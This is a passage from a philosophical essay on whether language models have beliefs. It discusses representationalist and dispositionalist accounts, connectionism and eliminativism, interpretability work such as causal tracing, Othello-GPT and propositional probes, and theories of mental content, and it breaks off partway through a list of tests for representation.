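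They support the argument with experiments. In one from the 1950s, participants sorted a pack of cards. Some had to pile up the spades and clubs, and others the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. These are the same cards, but the second group was much slower and made more mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the participants' beliefs about their task. Someone in the second group recognises a spade as a spade, and then has to work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. Saying that the two groups had different dispositions, as a dispositionalist could, only restates the difference that needs explaining.

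Other evidence concerns how beliefs change. In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants do a boring task, then asked them to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those paid $1 to say this later reported enjoying the task more than those paid $20. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it unpleasant to hold conflicting beliefs. Those who had lied for a dollar could not easily reconcile this with their belief that they were decent people, so they came to believe that they hadn't really lied. In related experiments, people who choose between two items they ranked almost equally go on to rank the chosen one higher. This effect also appears in people with amnesia who can't form new conscious memories, so it can't depend on their remembering the choice and justifying it to themselves.

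Among dispositionalists, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mainly criticise Eric Schwitzgebel, who replies in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* that representationalists commit themselves to a cartoon sketch of the mind. One of his examples is a driver who has read an email saying that a bridge is closed, but heads for the bridge anyway and remembers the email only as she approaches. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no plain yes or no answer to whether she believed on the way there that the bridge was closed, because she had some of the relevant dispositions and lacked others. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, she had stored the representation but failed to access it. Since access comes in degrees, they can explain why we hesitate about the case while still holding that there is a fact about what she had stored.

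Schwitzgebel also asks which representations cause an action. When the driver finally turns round, she might be acting on a representation that the bridge is closed, that it is closed today, or that this route is blocked. If nobody can say which, a representationalist may be claiming more detail than the evidence supports. This objection is fair for most everyday beliefs. It has less force in the card experiment, where the instructions determine which of two forms a participant is likely to use and the two forms lead to different results.

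A dispositionalist can also accept Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of all these experiments, agreeing that representations cause these effects in humans, and still deny that believing consists in having representations. Muscles explain how people swim, but a boat with a propeller moves through the water without them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that we should take belief to be whatever features in the best scientific explanation of it. That is a reasonable policy for human belief, but their evidence comes entirely from people, so it doesn't show that a network with the same dispositions and a different inner organisation would lack beliefs.

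Their account of B is also much more demanding than the formula requires. It includes the discomfort people feel when they meet evidence against their beliefs, and the tendency of some beliefs to grow stronger if left alone. A language model might meet neither condition yet have representations that guide its reasoning well. A representationalist who takes B from common-sense platitudes could still count such a model as a believer.

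### Dennett's chess program

Daniel Dennett's best-known objection to Fodor's formula is based on a remark he heard from the designer of a chess program about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for predicting the rival program's play, since an opponent could count on chasing its queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the program had that content. If the remark was literally true, the program had a belief without a representation of what it believed, and Fodor's formula is false.

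Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, first sets aside an uninteresting version of the case. A program might contain the rule "In these circumstances, bring out the highest-rated piece" and, as it runs, produce the goal of bringing out the queen, although the rule doesn't mention the queen. This is no problem for a representationalist, because what matters is which representations exist while the program is running. The objection works only if the program never produces a representation of that goal.

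Cummins describes how that could happen. Suppose the program considers its pieces from least to most valuable and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. The programmer intended this to stop the queen from coming out early. But the scoring system favours aggressive moves, and the other pieces have few of these in the opening, so the program soon rejects their moves and moves the queen. Its habit results from the search order and the scoring system together, neither of which represents that the queen should come out early.

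One reply to Dennett is that people store some beliefs explicitly and derive the others when they need them. This would also cover his example of the belief that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, which most people hold without ever having thought about it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reserve the word "belief" for what is explicitly stored and think experiments can find the boundary between stored and derived. All else being equal, someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which she has to infer. But other factors often affect speed too, and remembering an old password can take longer than making an easy inference. If beliefs are maps, fewer of them need to be derived, because a drawing of eight planets already shows that there are fewer than nine.

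This distinction explains the zebra case, because a person can infer the conclusion about overcoats from what she knows about zebras. It doesn't explain the chess program, which has no stored premises from which it could infer that the queen should come out early, even with more time. So a representationalist has to say that the designer's remark, however useful, did not report a belief.

Cummins argues that even if the programmer had written the instruction "If it is early in the game, bring out the queen", the program would carry out this rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, and it can use those representations to work out a move and replace them when the opponent plays. But it can't use the instruction as a premise or check whether any evidence supports it. For Cummins, the main necessary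 conditions for belief are that the representation exists in the system as it runs, that it is available for reasoning, and that evidence can count for or against it. Fodor similarly wrote in 1987 that a thinker has to represent what it thinks about but not necessarily the rules by which it thinks.

Dennett can reply that the remark helps opponents predict the program's opening moves, and that an attribution of belief need do no more. Representationalists want more from it. Someone who took the remark literally would also expect the program to defend its opinion, or to change its mind after repeatedly losing the queen, and nothing in Cummins's version of the program would lead it to do either.

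### Looking for representations in a language model

For a language model to believe p, the formula requires that it have something that means p and use it in a way that amounts to B. Text in the context window clearly meets the first condition. The sentence "The shop closes at five" has the structure that language-of-thought theorists look for. It exists while the model is running, the model can use it as a premise, and a later message can correct it.

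However, this sentence differs from Fodor's inner sentences because the model has to interpret it, by turning it into activations, before using it. Fodor's inner sentences can't work like that, because if a thinker needed another inner sentence to interpret each one, the process would never end. The text may therefore be less like a belief than like a note someone reads to form one. A defender of the view that language agents have beliefs can answer that the believer is the whole agent, and that the file is internal to it.

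The second condition is also uncertain for text the model writes itself. Chalmers notes that a model's written chain of reasoning is often a false account of why the model reached its answer, and probably leaves out a good deal. If a model writes "The shop closes at five, so a courier must leave by twenty past four", but would have given the same deadline without the first clause, then that clause played no part in its reasoning and was a representation with the right content outside the belief box.

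Activations are a better match for the kind of representation that a system uses without having to read it. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes on the model's activations, the researchers could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they changed the activations so that a probe would decode a different board, the model's moves changed to fit that board. The activations seem to work like a map that guides the model's moves. The map has an element for each square, and changing one element affects which moves the model makes elsewhere on the board.

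Other activations may be more like sentences. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who built a probe for short texts about where people live. The probe picks out the names and countries, finds which name the model has linked with which country, and assembles propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." The model appears to mark this link in a separate part of its activations, so the proposition has identifiable parts and something that joins them.

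The difficulty with activations is B, since a model would also need to keep track of where Greg lives in a story it took to be fiction. The case for belief is somewhat stronger for Othello-GPT, because its representation of the board guides its choice of moves. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar that allows some sequences and forbids others, so success at Othello may not show that a model reasons about the world. They also mention evidence that the model relies partly on a collection of shortcuts. Its representation of the board may therefore explain only some of its moves.

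The weights, which persist between conversations, fit the formula least well, because the model never uses a weight as a premise. In this respect they resemble the instructions of Cummins's chess program, which the machine carries out but the program does not represent. Weights that produce "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France might amount to a rule for answering the question, without representing the fact that Paris is the capital.

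The weights also don't change in response to evidence once training is over. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a believer must be able to revise her beliefs when the evidence is strongly against them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can revise its view within a conversation, as its activations respond to what the user writes. But they accept that, if Helton is right, a model might have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones.

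A representationalist could avoid this result by relaxing the formula for beliefs that aren't in use. She might say that a model has a stored belief that Paris is the capital of France if its weights reliably produce an activation with that content when the fact is relevant, and the model then uses the activation as a belief. This brings her close to dispositionalism, because the stored belief is now a disposition to produce a representation. But she may have to accept something similar for people, because if the brain stores memories in the strengths of the connections between nerve cells, a sleeping person's belief about Paris may not be a separate sentence or map either.

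Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would resist this move, since they hold that minds store beliefs in the same literal sense in which computers store data. In a database, an engineer can find the record for France and change the capital without altering the other records. If a model stores beliefs in this sense, it should be possible to find something in its weights that represents Paris as the capital of France and to change it without altering the model's other beliefs.

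## Can a network that stores everything in the same weights have separate beliefs?

A neural network spreads what it has learned over weights that it also uses for everything else. If beliefs have to be separate, like the records in a database, such a network may have none. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, turned this worry into an argument about people. "Connectionism" was then the usual name for modelling the mind with neural networks, and "folk psychology" means the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. (William Ramsey, one of the three, is not the Frank Ramsey of the Ramsey sentence.)

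Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then there are no beliefs, just as there are no witches. Philosophers call the view that there are no beliefs eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues didn't claim that human memory does work this way. They expected opponents of connectionism, such as Fodor, to reply that people obviously have beliefs, so the mind is not such a network. This reply doesn't work for a language model, which certainly is a network and does not obviously have beliefs.

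### What common sense expects of beliefs

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete, semantically interpretable and causally effective. They call this combination propositional modularity.

Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He needs many other beliefs about cars and refrigerators to have this one, but once he has them, he can gain or lose it by itself. However, Egan (1995) argues in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that beliefs really come and go in small clusters, since someone who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something.

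Beliefs are semantically interpretable because each has a content, and in common-sense psychology we use these contents to generalise about people. For example, people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby. We therefore expect everyone who believes this to share something psychologically important, however much they differ otherwise.

The causal requirement is demanding because common sense assumes there is a fact about which beliefs a person used in an inference, even when other beliefs would have led to the same conclusion. For example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. He may have used only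 the belief about the train, only the belief about the hotel, or both.

### Sixteen sentences, then seventeen

To show how a network could fail to meet these expectations, Ramsey and colleagues trained a very small network, Network A, to classify sixteen sentences as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". Each sentence had a code of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. If every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network had 68 weights and five biases, which are fixed numbers that the hidden and output units add to their totals.

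Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set, so it was not just a lookup table.

Ramsey and colleagues contrasted this with an older kind of model, the semantic network, in which every stored proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A psychologist can remove the node for one proposition without changing the others, and can ask whether a search of memory activated that node. Network A has no such node for "Dogs have fur". Each weight affects the answers to many sentences, and each answer depends on many weights. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition played a part in an answer.

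They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from those of Network A in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added sentence. A third network, trained on a few more or fewer sentences, would have different weights again. All of these networks store the information that dogs have fur, but they have no feature in common that can be described in terms of their weights and units. If human memory works this way, the common-sense view that everyone who believes that dogs have fur forms a natural psychological group is wrong.

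But a theory can be wrong about something that exists. When Copernicus's theory replaced Ptolemy's, astronomers didn't conclude that there were no planets. Chemists did conclude that there was no phlogiston, the substance burning things were once thought to give off, because nothing in the new chemistry resembled it closely enough. Ramsey and colleagues thought beliefs would be rejected in the same way if memory turned out to be like Network A, since nothing in the network is even roughly like a separate belief. They admitted that there is no general rule for such cases and that their conclusion is a judgement call.

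The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Network B was trained separately, rather than by training Network A further, and separate runs on different data can easily produce different weights throughout. A better test of whether a network can gain one belief at a time would be to change a single network so that one answer changes.

A network can change its answer to one sentence without changing its answer to another, even when both answers depend on the same weights. A unit with two weights shows how. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Let the input (1, 1) stand for "Dogs have fur" and (1, −1) for "Fish have fleas". Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 correctly give 1 for the dog sentence and 0 for the fish sentence. An engineer who wants the unit to accept the fish sentence can change the weights to 1 and 0, which raises the output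 for that sentence to 1 and leaves the output for the dog sentence at 1.

The trick works because she changed the weights by (0.5, −0.5), a multiple of the code for the fish sentence, which is at right angles to the code for the dog sentence. The fish sentence is stored in a direction in which the weights can move, rather than in either weight. The separation is imperfect when codes overlap, as they do in Network A, or when there are more sentences than independent directions, so changing one answer will disturb others. Whether a distributed network has functionally discrete states is therefore partly a matter of degree, and failing to find a separate part for each sentence does not settle it.

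Ramsey and colleagues anticipated something like this. Critics had pointed out that a word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still erase it without changing the rest of the text. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering a hidden encoding of this kind in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to their critics to find one.

### Looking elsewhere for the beliefs

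Gary Cottrell, Adrian Cussins and others suggested looking for beliefs in a network's activations instead of its weights. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. No other sentence produces this pattern, so perhaps the pattern is the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence.

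Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that the lasting belief is instead the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that the disposition lasts, but objected that it isn't separate in the right way, because the same weights underlie all the network's dispositions. They therefore saw no way to say that Clouseau's disposition concerning the train was active while the one concerning the hotel was not.

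Their reply to Cottrell and Cussins is an objection only to treating activations as dispositional beliefs. A pattern that exists briefly could still be an occurrent belief, and Egan sees no reason why occurrent and dispositional beliefs must be the same kind of state. She points out that a computer with sentence-like symbols has a similar problem, because it can't have a separate symbol for each of a person's standing beliefs. Network A also has only one pattern of hidden activity at a time, whereas language models compute a vector for every token at every layer, and different vectors can carry different propositions at once.

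Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* describes and criticises Andy Clark's proposal for identifying which belief caused an action. Suppose a woman sees a car crash and dials 999. She wouldn't have dialled if she hadn't believed there was a crash, but she would have dialled even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. On Clark's proposal, the belief about the crash therefore caused the call, and we can say so without finding a separate state for it in her head.

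Stich objects that Clouseau has a spare belief. Suppose he actually reasoned from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and still accused the butler, so Clark's test gives the wrong result. This is a good objection to a test that looks only at whether the conclusion would have changed. But a distributed network could still have used one belief rather than the other, and an experimenter may be able to tell which by following the steps that led to its conclusion on that occasion.

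Egan's main criticism is that the argument's step from "no separate part represents p" to "the representation of p causes nothing" is too quick, because a distributed state can have effects. She gives the example of the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which plays a distinct causal role in genetics even though the chemicals that make it up may not form a unit of interest to a biochemist. Likewise, people may ordinarily describe beliefs as separate causes without claiming that they are separate at every lower level. She also cites Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel's simple distributed network, in which one can add or delete a single representation.

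Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, goes further and doubts that everyday psychology is a theory at all. He calls it a craft that people are extremely good at, and he thinks they can be mistaken about how it works without being any worse at it. On his view, a network that stores nothing separately could still have beliefs, provided that attributing beliefs to it predicts what it does. Egan's reply gives up less of everyday psychology, because she keeps the idea that beliefs cause actions. But she still has to explain what in a network makes one belief rather than another the cause of an action.

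Stich later came to doubt the last step, which infers that there are no beliefs from the claim that common sense is wrong about them. If "belief" refers only to states that fit nearly everything common sense says about beliefs, a few errors would mean that there are none. But if it refers to whatever inner state psychologists eventually find behind our talk of belief, there could be beliefs even if common sense were wrong about almost all of their properties. Stich came to think that there is probably no fact about which standard is right, and that eliminativism may therefore be neither true nor false. Researchers can still investigate by experiment which parts of propositional modularity a given network satisfies, because that question doesn't depend on what "belief" refers to.

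### John loves Mary

Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had made a different argument against connectionism in 1988. They observed that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This property is called systematicity. Millière and Buckner define it for language as a lawful relation between linguistic abilities, and distinguish it from productivity, the ability to produce and understand endlessly many new sentences.

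A language of thought explains systematicity easily. The thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John have the same parts in a different arrangement, so a thinker with the parts and the rules for combining them can have both. But nothing about being a network prevents a system from learning to represent the first without the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that engineers could build a network with structured symbols in it, but thought it would merely be a way of running a language of thought, as a computer's chips are a way of running its programs.

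One answer is that thought isn't systematic in general. Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, says that an animal may think a lion wants to eat it, but that we have no reason to suppose the animal could think that it wants to eat the lion. He regards systematicity as a product of language, which humans added to much older mental machinery. This answer is plausible for animals, but it helps little with language models, because they learn from human language and have to reproduce whatever is systematic in it.

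Others denied that networks lack structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had made many attempts to build structured representations. The best known is Paul Smolensky's. Let the vectors j and m stand for John and Mary, and a and b for the roles of lover and beloved. Multiplying every entry of j by every entry of a gives a grid of numbers, j⊗a, which stands for John as the lover. The two thoughts are then sums of such grids:

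John loves Mary = j⊗a + m⊗b

Mary loves John = m⊗a + j⊗b

If a and b are at right angles and each has length one, multiplying the first sum by a gives back j. A network can therefore recover who loves whom, even though any number in the grid may depend on both people.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that a network containing the sum doesn't contain j⊗a, any more than a bank balance contains the separate deposits. In their view, a part that isn't there can't have effects, so it can't explain how the network reasons. In 1990, Chalmers trained one network to compress sentences into vectors and another to turn the vectors for active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", directly into the vectors for their passive forms. The second network also succeeded with sentences he hadn't trained it on. It never unpacked the sentences into words, so their structure must have been available to it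 in the compressed form.

Chalmers also argued that if Fodor and Pylyshyn's case showed that networks can't be systematic, it would rule out even networks that run a language of thought, which Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted are possible. They could answer that they only wanted to know why thinkers have to be systematic, and that being a network doesn't explain this. This seems right, but training may supply the explanation. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 experiment in which Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text where each verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words came between them, though nobody had built in that rule. But the experiment concerns grammar, and a model with good grammar might still reason unevenly about who did what to whom.

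### Tracing the Eiffel Tower

Neither side in 1990 could look for a particular fact inside a network that knew thousands of them. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method for doing so, causal tracing, which Chalmers describes for the language model GPT-J and the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which it answers "Paris", and record all its activations.
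2. They run the same text again but distort the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answers "Paris".
3. They repeat the distorted run, this time putting back one of the recorded activations, and see how far the original answer returns.
4. They do this for each position in the text and each layer.

An activation's score is the change in the probability of "Paris" when that activation is restored in the distorted run. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.40, for example, the score is 0.38.

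Activations at the last word in the last layer score highly, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. A second group of high scores appeared in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as a sign that the model retrieves the fact there. They then altered the weights of a middle layer so that the model answered "Rome", and some of its related answers changed to match. Their edit relies on the same idea as the two-weight example, since they treated the layer as a memory in which an engineer can change one answer while disturbing others as little as possible.

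This looked like the hidden encoding that Ramsey and colleagues had challenged their critics to find, but later work made the result less clear. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers picked out by causal tracing were a poor guide to which layers were best to edit. Researchers could often change a fact just as well by altering weights elsewhere. Causal tracing shows which activations matter on one occasion, but it seems not to show where the weights store the fact.

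A restored activation could also get a high score without containing the fact itself. The distortion obscures which building the text is about, so an activation that restored only the information "this is the Eiffel Tower" would let later layers look up "Paris". Chalmers adds that the method seems sensitive to words rather than concepts, since the model handles "cheese" and the French "fromage" quite separately.

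*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found activity standing for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with activity standing for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. The model is in roughly Clouseau's position, with two routes to one conclusion, and the researchers could see that it used both. However, they traced the routes in a simplified stand-in for the model before testing them on the model itself, so they may have missed some of what happened.

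### Who lives where

Facts that a model has just read are easier to study than facts from its training. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues built propositional probes, which extract facts about the input text from a model's activations. When a model reads "Greg lives in Italy. Carol lives in Japan," it has to bind each name to the right country, because a list of the active concepts would be the same if the countries were swapped.

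Chalmers explains that bound vectors have the same values in a "binding subspace", a small set of directions within the much larger space of activations. In a toy version with only two such directions, the vectors for Greg and Italy might both have the values (1, 0), and those for Carol and Japan (0, 1), while the rest of each vector encodes which person or country it represents. The probes pair each name with its country by comparing the values in the binding subspace.

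In an earlier experiment, from 2023, Feng and Jacob Steinhardt edited the activations that carried the binding, and the model then answered questions as though the people had exchanged attributes. The model itself was therefore using the binding, which largely answers the objection that the probes do the binding and the model only supplies the pieces. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network would have this kind of structure only if it ran a language of thought, and the model had acquired it through training.

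The method is still narrow, because researchers have to choose the relations and the possible names and countries in advance. Chalmers calls it "highly regimented". Earlier work on binding in short lists had suggested that models retrieve a bound item by its position in the text. *Mixing Mechanisms*, a 2025 study by Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, found that this becomes unreliable for items in the middle of longer lists, and that models combine it with two other mechanisms. One finds the item through the word bound to it, and the other through a direct pointer to the item. So a model may have no single format for the proposition that Greg lives in Italy.

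### How much of propositional modularity survives?

The evidence is strongest for causal effectiveness. Ramsey and colleagues thought it was senseless to ask whether one representation in a distributed network had contributed to an answer. Researchers have since answered this question many times by changing the activations that represent a country, a state or a binding. They have also found cases where a represented proposition did not affect the answer. In Feng's study, a malicious instruction in the text could make the model answer wrongly while probes still recovered what the text had said about the person. But the Dallas example suggests that several routes often contribute at once, in different amounts. People ordinarily accept that Clouseau may have used both beliefs, but the everyday concept of belief includes little about degrees of contribution.

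Semantic interpretability applies fairly well to activations and poorly to weights. Feng's probes, trained on simple English sentences, recovered whole propositions and also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. We would expect this if the probes were reading states with contents rather than traces of particular words. Semantic interpretability doesn't require each unit to have a meaning. Dennett described networks in which one unit is active whenever the subject is dogs, but disabling it barely affects how the network deals with dogs, while disabling the apparently meaningless units stops the network from working. For weights, the separate treatment of "cheese" and "fromage" suggests that a model may sometimes store something closer to a habit with a word than to a fact about the world.

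Functional discreteness is the hardest of the three to establish. Within a single run, researchers can replace Texas with California, or change one square on Othello-GPT's board, and the model's output changes accordingly. Engineers can also edit the weights to change one answer, but this usually affects some others, and the best place to make the edit may not be where the model normally recalls the fact. This separation is less clean than when Henry forgets only where he put his keys, but it is more than Ramsey and colleagues thought such a network could offer. Their comparison of beliefs with phlogiston now looks too strong, since these networks have states with at least some of the features that people ordinarily ascribe to beliefs. If stored facts turn out to be inseparable, the natural conclusion would be that a model has separate occurrent beliefs but no separate dispositional ones.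 Its memory would then be more like a skill than a set of records, because it could produce a particular judgement when needed without containing it.

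## What makes an activation pattern about something in the world?

Feng's probes recovered "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations, but the researchers supplied that interpretation when they trained the probes on examples labelled with names and countries. The activations are lists of numbers. Nothing in such a list shows whether it is about Italy, the word "Italy" or nothing at all, and Fodor's formula for belief does not settle the question.

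Theories of content are attempts to explain meaning in terms of physical facts, such as what causes a state or what it correlates with. Any such theory has to pick out what the state is about from all the other things connected with it. It also has to allow for error, because people can have false beliefs.

### Correlations and causes

Smoke carries information about fire, and Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this kind of relation. According to Dretske, a state carries the information that p if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of p given that state is 1. Others require only that the state makes p more likely, or measure the connection as mutual information. For a property Z and activations h, this is

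I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before looking at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the subject of a sentence is equally likely to be singular or plural, H(Z) is one bit. If the activations determine which it is, H(Z | h) is zero, and the activations carry one bit of information about grammatical number.

Activation patterns easily meet the condition of carrying information about something in the world. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains that a successful probe guarantees a certain amount of mutual information between the activations and the property it predicts, since a probe can't extract more information than the activations contain. But almost anything meets this condition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto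 also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, though the map doesn't represent the ink.

Error is a further problem, because on Dretske's definition a state can't carry the information that p when p is false. His solution was that a state represents whatever it carries information about by the end of a learning period, and continues to represent it from then on, even if the state later occurs when p is false. The obvious learning period for a language model is training, but the training text includes novels, jokes and mistakes, so few activations could have made any fact about the world certain.

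Fodor's own theory explains meaning in terms of causes. Zebras cause people to think of zebras, but so do cleverly painted mules, so the theory has to explain why the thought means *zebra* and not *zebra or painted mule*. Fodor answered that painted mules cause the thought only because zebras do, whereas zebras would still cause it even if painted mules never had. He called this relation asymmetric dependence.

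A language model's activations for cats respond to text, not to cats. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that there is still a causal chain from cats to the activations, because cats caused people to write the text. They add that causal theories already need to allow for indirect connections. In an example from Dennis Stampe, a drop in air pressure moves a barometer and brings on a storm. The barometer represents the storm, although neither causes the other.

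A long chain may not satisfy Fodor's rule, however. Suppose people stopped using the word "cat" for cats. The word would still activate the same pattern in an already trained model, but cats would no longer influence that pattern. If the model instead stopped responding to the word, the pattern's connection with cats would disappear too. The connection with cats therefore depends on the connection with the word, and not the other way round. By Fodor's rule, the pattern means the word "cat".

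The best reply is that what a pattern is about may not depend on any single word. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. A pattern connected to the words for "cat" in all three languages could lose its connection to any one of them and keep the others, and what the words have in common is that people use them for cats. This reply is less convincing for a model like GPT-J, which handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately.

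### What a state is for

Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander have developed in different forms, explain error by the fact that a thing can have a function without performing it. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, on these theories, a state represents what it has the function of representing, even when it fails.

Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. These states spread because toads that had them caught more flies. Neander concludes that they represent small, dark, moving objects. Millikan looks instead at the mechanisms that use the states. Snapping and swallowing help a toad only if the object is food, so on her account the states represent food. If a toad snaps at a moving pellet, it has made a mistake on Millikan's account but not on Neander's. Neander and Millikan agree about the toad's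 history, which suggests that a history of selection may not be enough to determine exactly what a state represents.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network's states functions, as natural selection does for animals, because weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, much as traits that improve fitness do. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction that lowers the error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant because both training and natural selection establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

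This is a good reason to think that training confers functions, but which functions it confers is less clear. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, so an activation for cats may have the function of tracking what people write about cats. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that fine-tuning gives activations the function of tracking things in the world, because it trains models on tasks that involve the world. But Lederman and Mahowald object in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that models without this further training also produce text that seems meaningful.

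A harder case for teleosemantics is a network that nobody trained. Suppose an engineer fills a network with random numbers that happen to be exactly the weights of Othello-GPT, which was trained on lists of Othello moves. The new network makes the same predictions, and the same probes recover the board from its activations. But it has no history of selection, so according to teleosemantics its activations represent nothing. Donald Davidson described a human version, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact duplicate of him. Teleosemantics implies that the duplicate would have no thoughts, which many people find hard to accept.

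A teleosemanticist can point to cases where history does seem to matter. Lederman and Mahowald judge that if the wind blew sand into the shape of "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the marks would mean nothing, although they would look exactly like a sentence someone wrote. But the marks would do nothing after they appeared, whereas the chance network would go on tracking the board from game to game. We could predict its next move from its present activations and how it uses them, without knowing its history.

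History is more useful for explaining why an output is a mistake. When the trained network predicts an illegal move, it fails at what training selected it to do. An illegal move predicted by the chance network is not a mistake unless something else sets a standard for that network. An engineer could set one by testing the network and keeping it because it predicts legal moves. Its activations might then acquire functions even though nothing inside the network has changed, just as a stone acquires one when someone uses it as a doorstop.

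### Resemblance and inference

According to structural theories, which don't depend on history, a representation has parts whose relations mirror the relations among the things it represents, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein cite several results that fit this idea. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, examples that paired names of reddish colours with the numbers computers use to display them. The model could then predict the numbers for blues. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to estimate the locations of places from Llama-2's activations for their names, and the estimates closely matched the real locations.

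The weakness of structural theories is that different things can have the same structure. Turning an Othello board 180 degrees swaps squares A1 and H8 but leaves the starting position and the rules the same. So if a network has 64 states arranged like the squares of the board, they match the turned board equally well. The resemblance can't determine whether a particular state stands for A1 or H8. The state stands for A1 because the token "A1" in the list of moves affects it in a way "H8" doesn't, which is a causal fact. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure may need to be combined with something else.

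Inferential-role theories, also called conceptual-role theories, explain a state's content by how it leads to and follows from other states. For instance, a state means *A and B* if a thinker moves to it from the separate claims A and B and can move from it back to either. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply this approach to language models, whose internal states have rich relations to one another. On their view, a model's words can be meaningful even if it has never perceived what they refer to.

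If all of a state's connections contribute to its content, however, any two models that reason differently about cats have different concepts of cats. And connections among states inside a model don't seem to explain how any of them is about something outside it. Harding describes two ways to address the second problem. One is to add a separate account of reference, such as a causal theory, as Pavlick does. The other is to count the system's interactions with things outside it as part of a state's role, though Ned Block argued that this amounts to adding a separate account of reference.

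Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from the theories instead of choosing between them. They argue that language models satisfy all five: the models' states carry information, affect what the models do, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. On this basis, they hold that language models represent the world, though they acknowledge contrary results, such as models that predict well on navigation tasks but have incoherent internal maps.

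This strategy makes the conclusion less dependent on any one theory. But the evidence comes from several models, including Othello-GPT, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama-2. One model's states may mirror the structure of colours, and another's may affect its moves in a game, without any single state meeting all five conditions. To find one that does, researchers need to study the same states in several ways, as they have with Othello-GPT.

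### Harding's tests and Othello-GPT

Harding proposes three tests for whether a network's activations represent a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property. Researchers check this with a probe, using inputs on which they did not train it.
- **Use:** the network relies on this information to perform its task. Researchers check this by removing the information, leaving everything else in the activations as it was, and seeing whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
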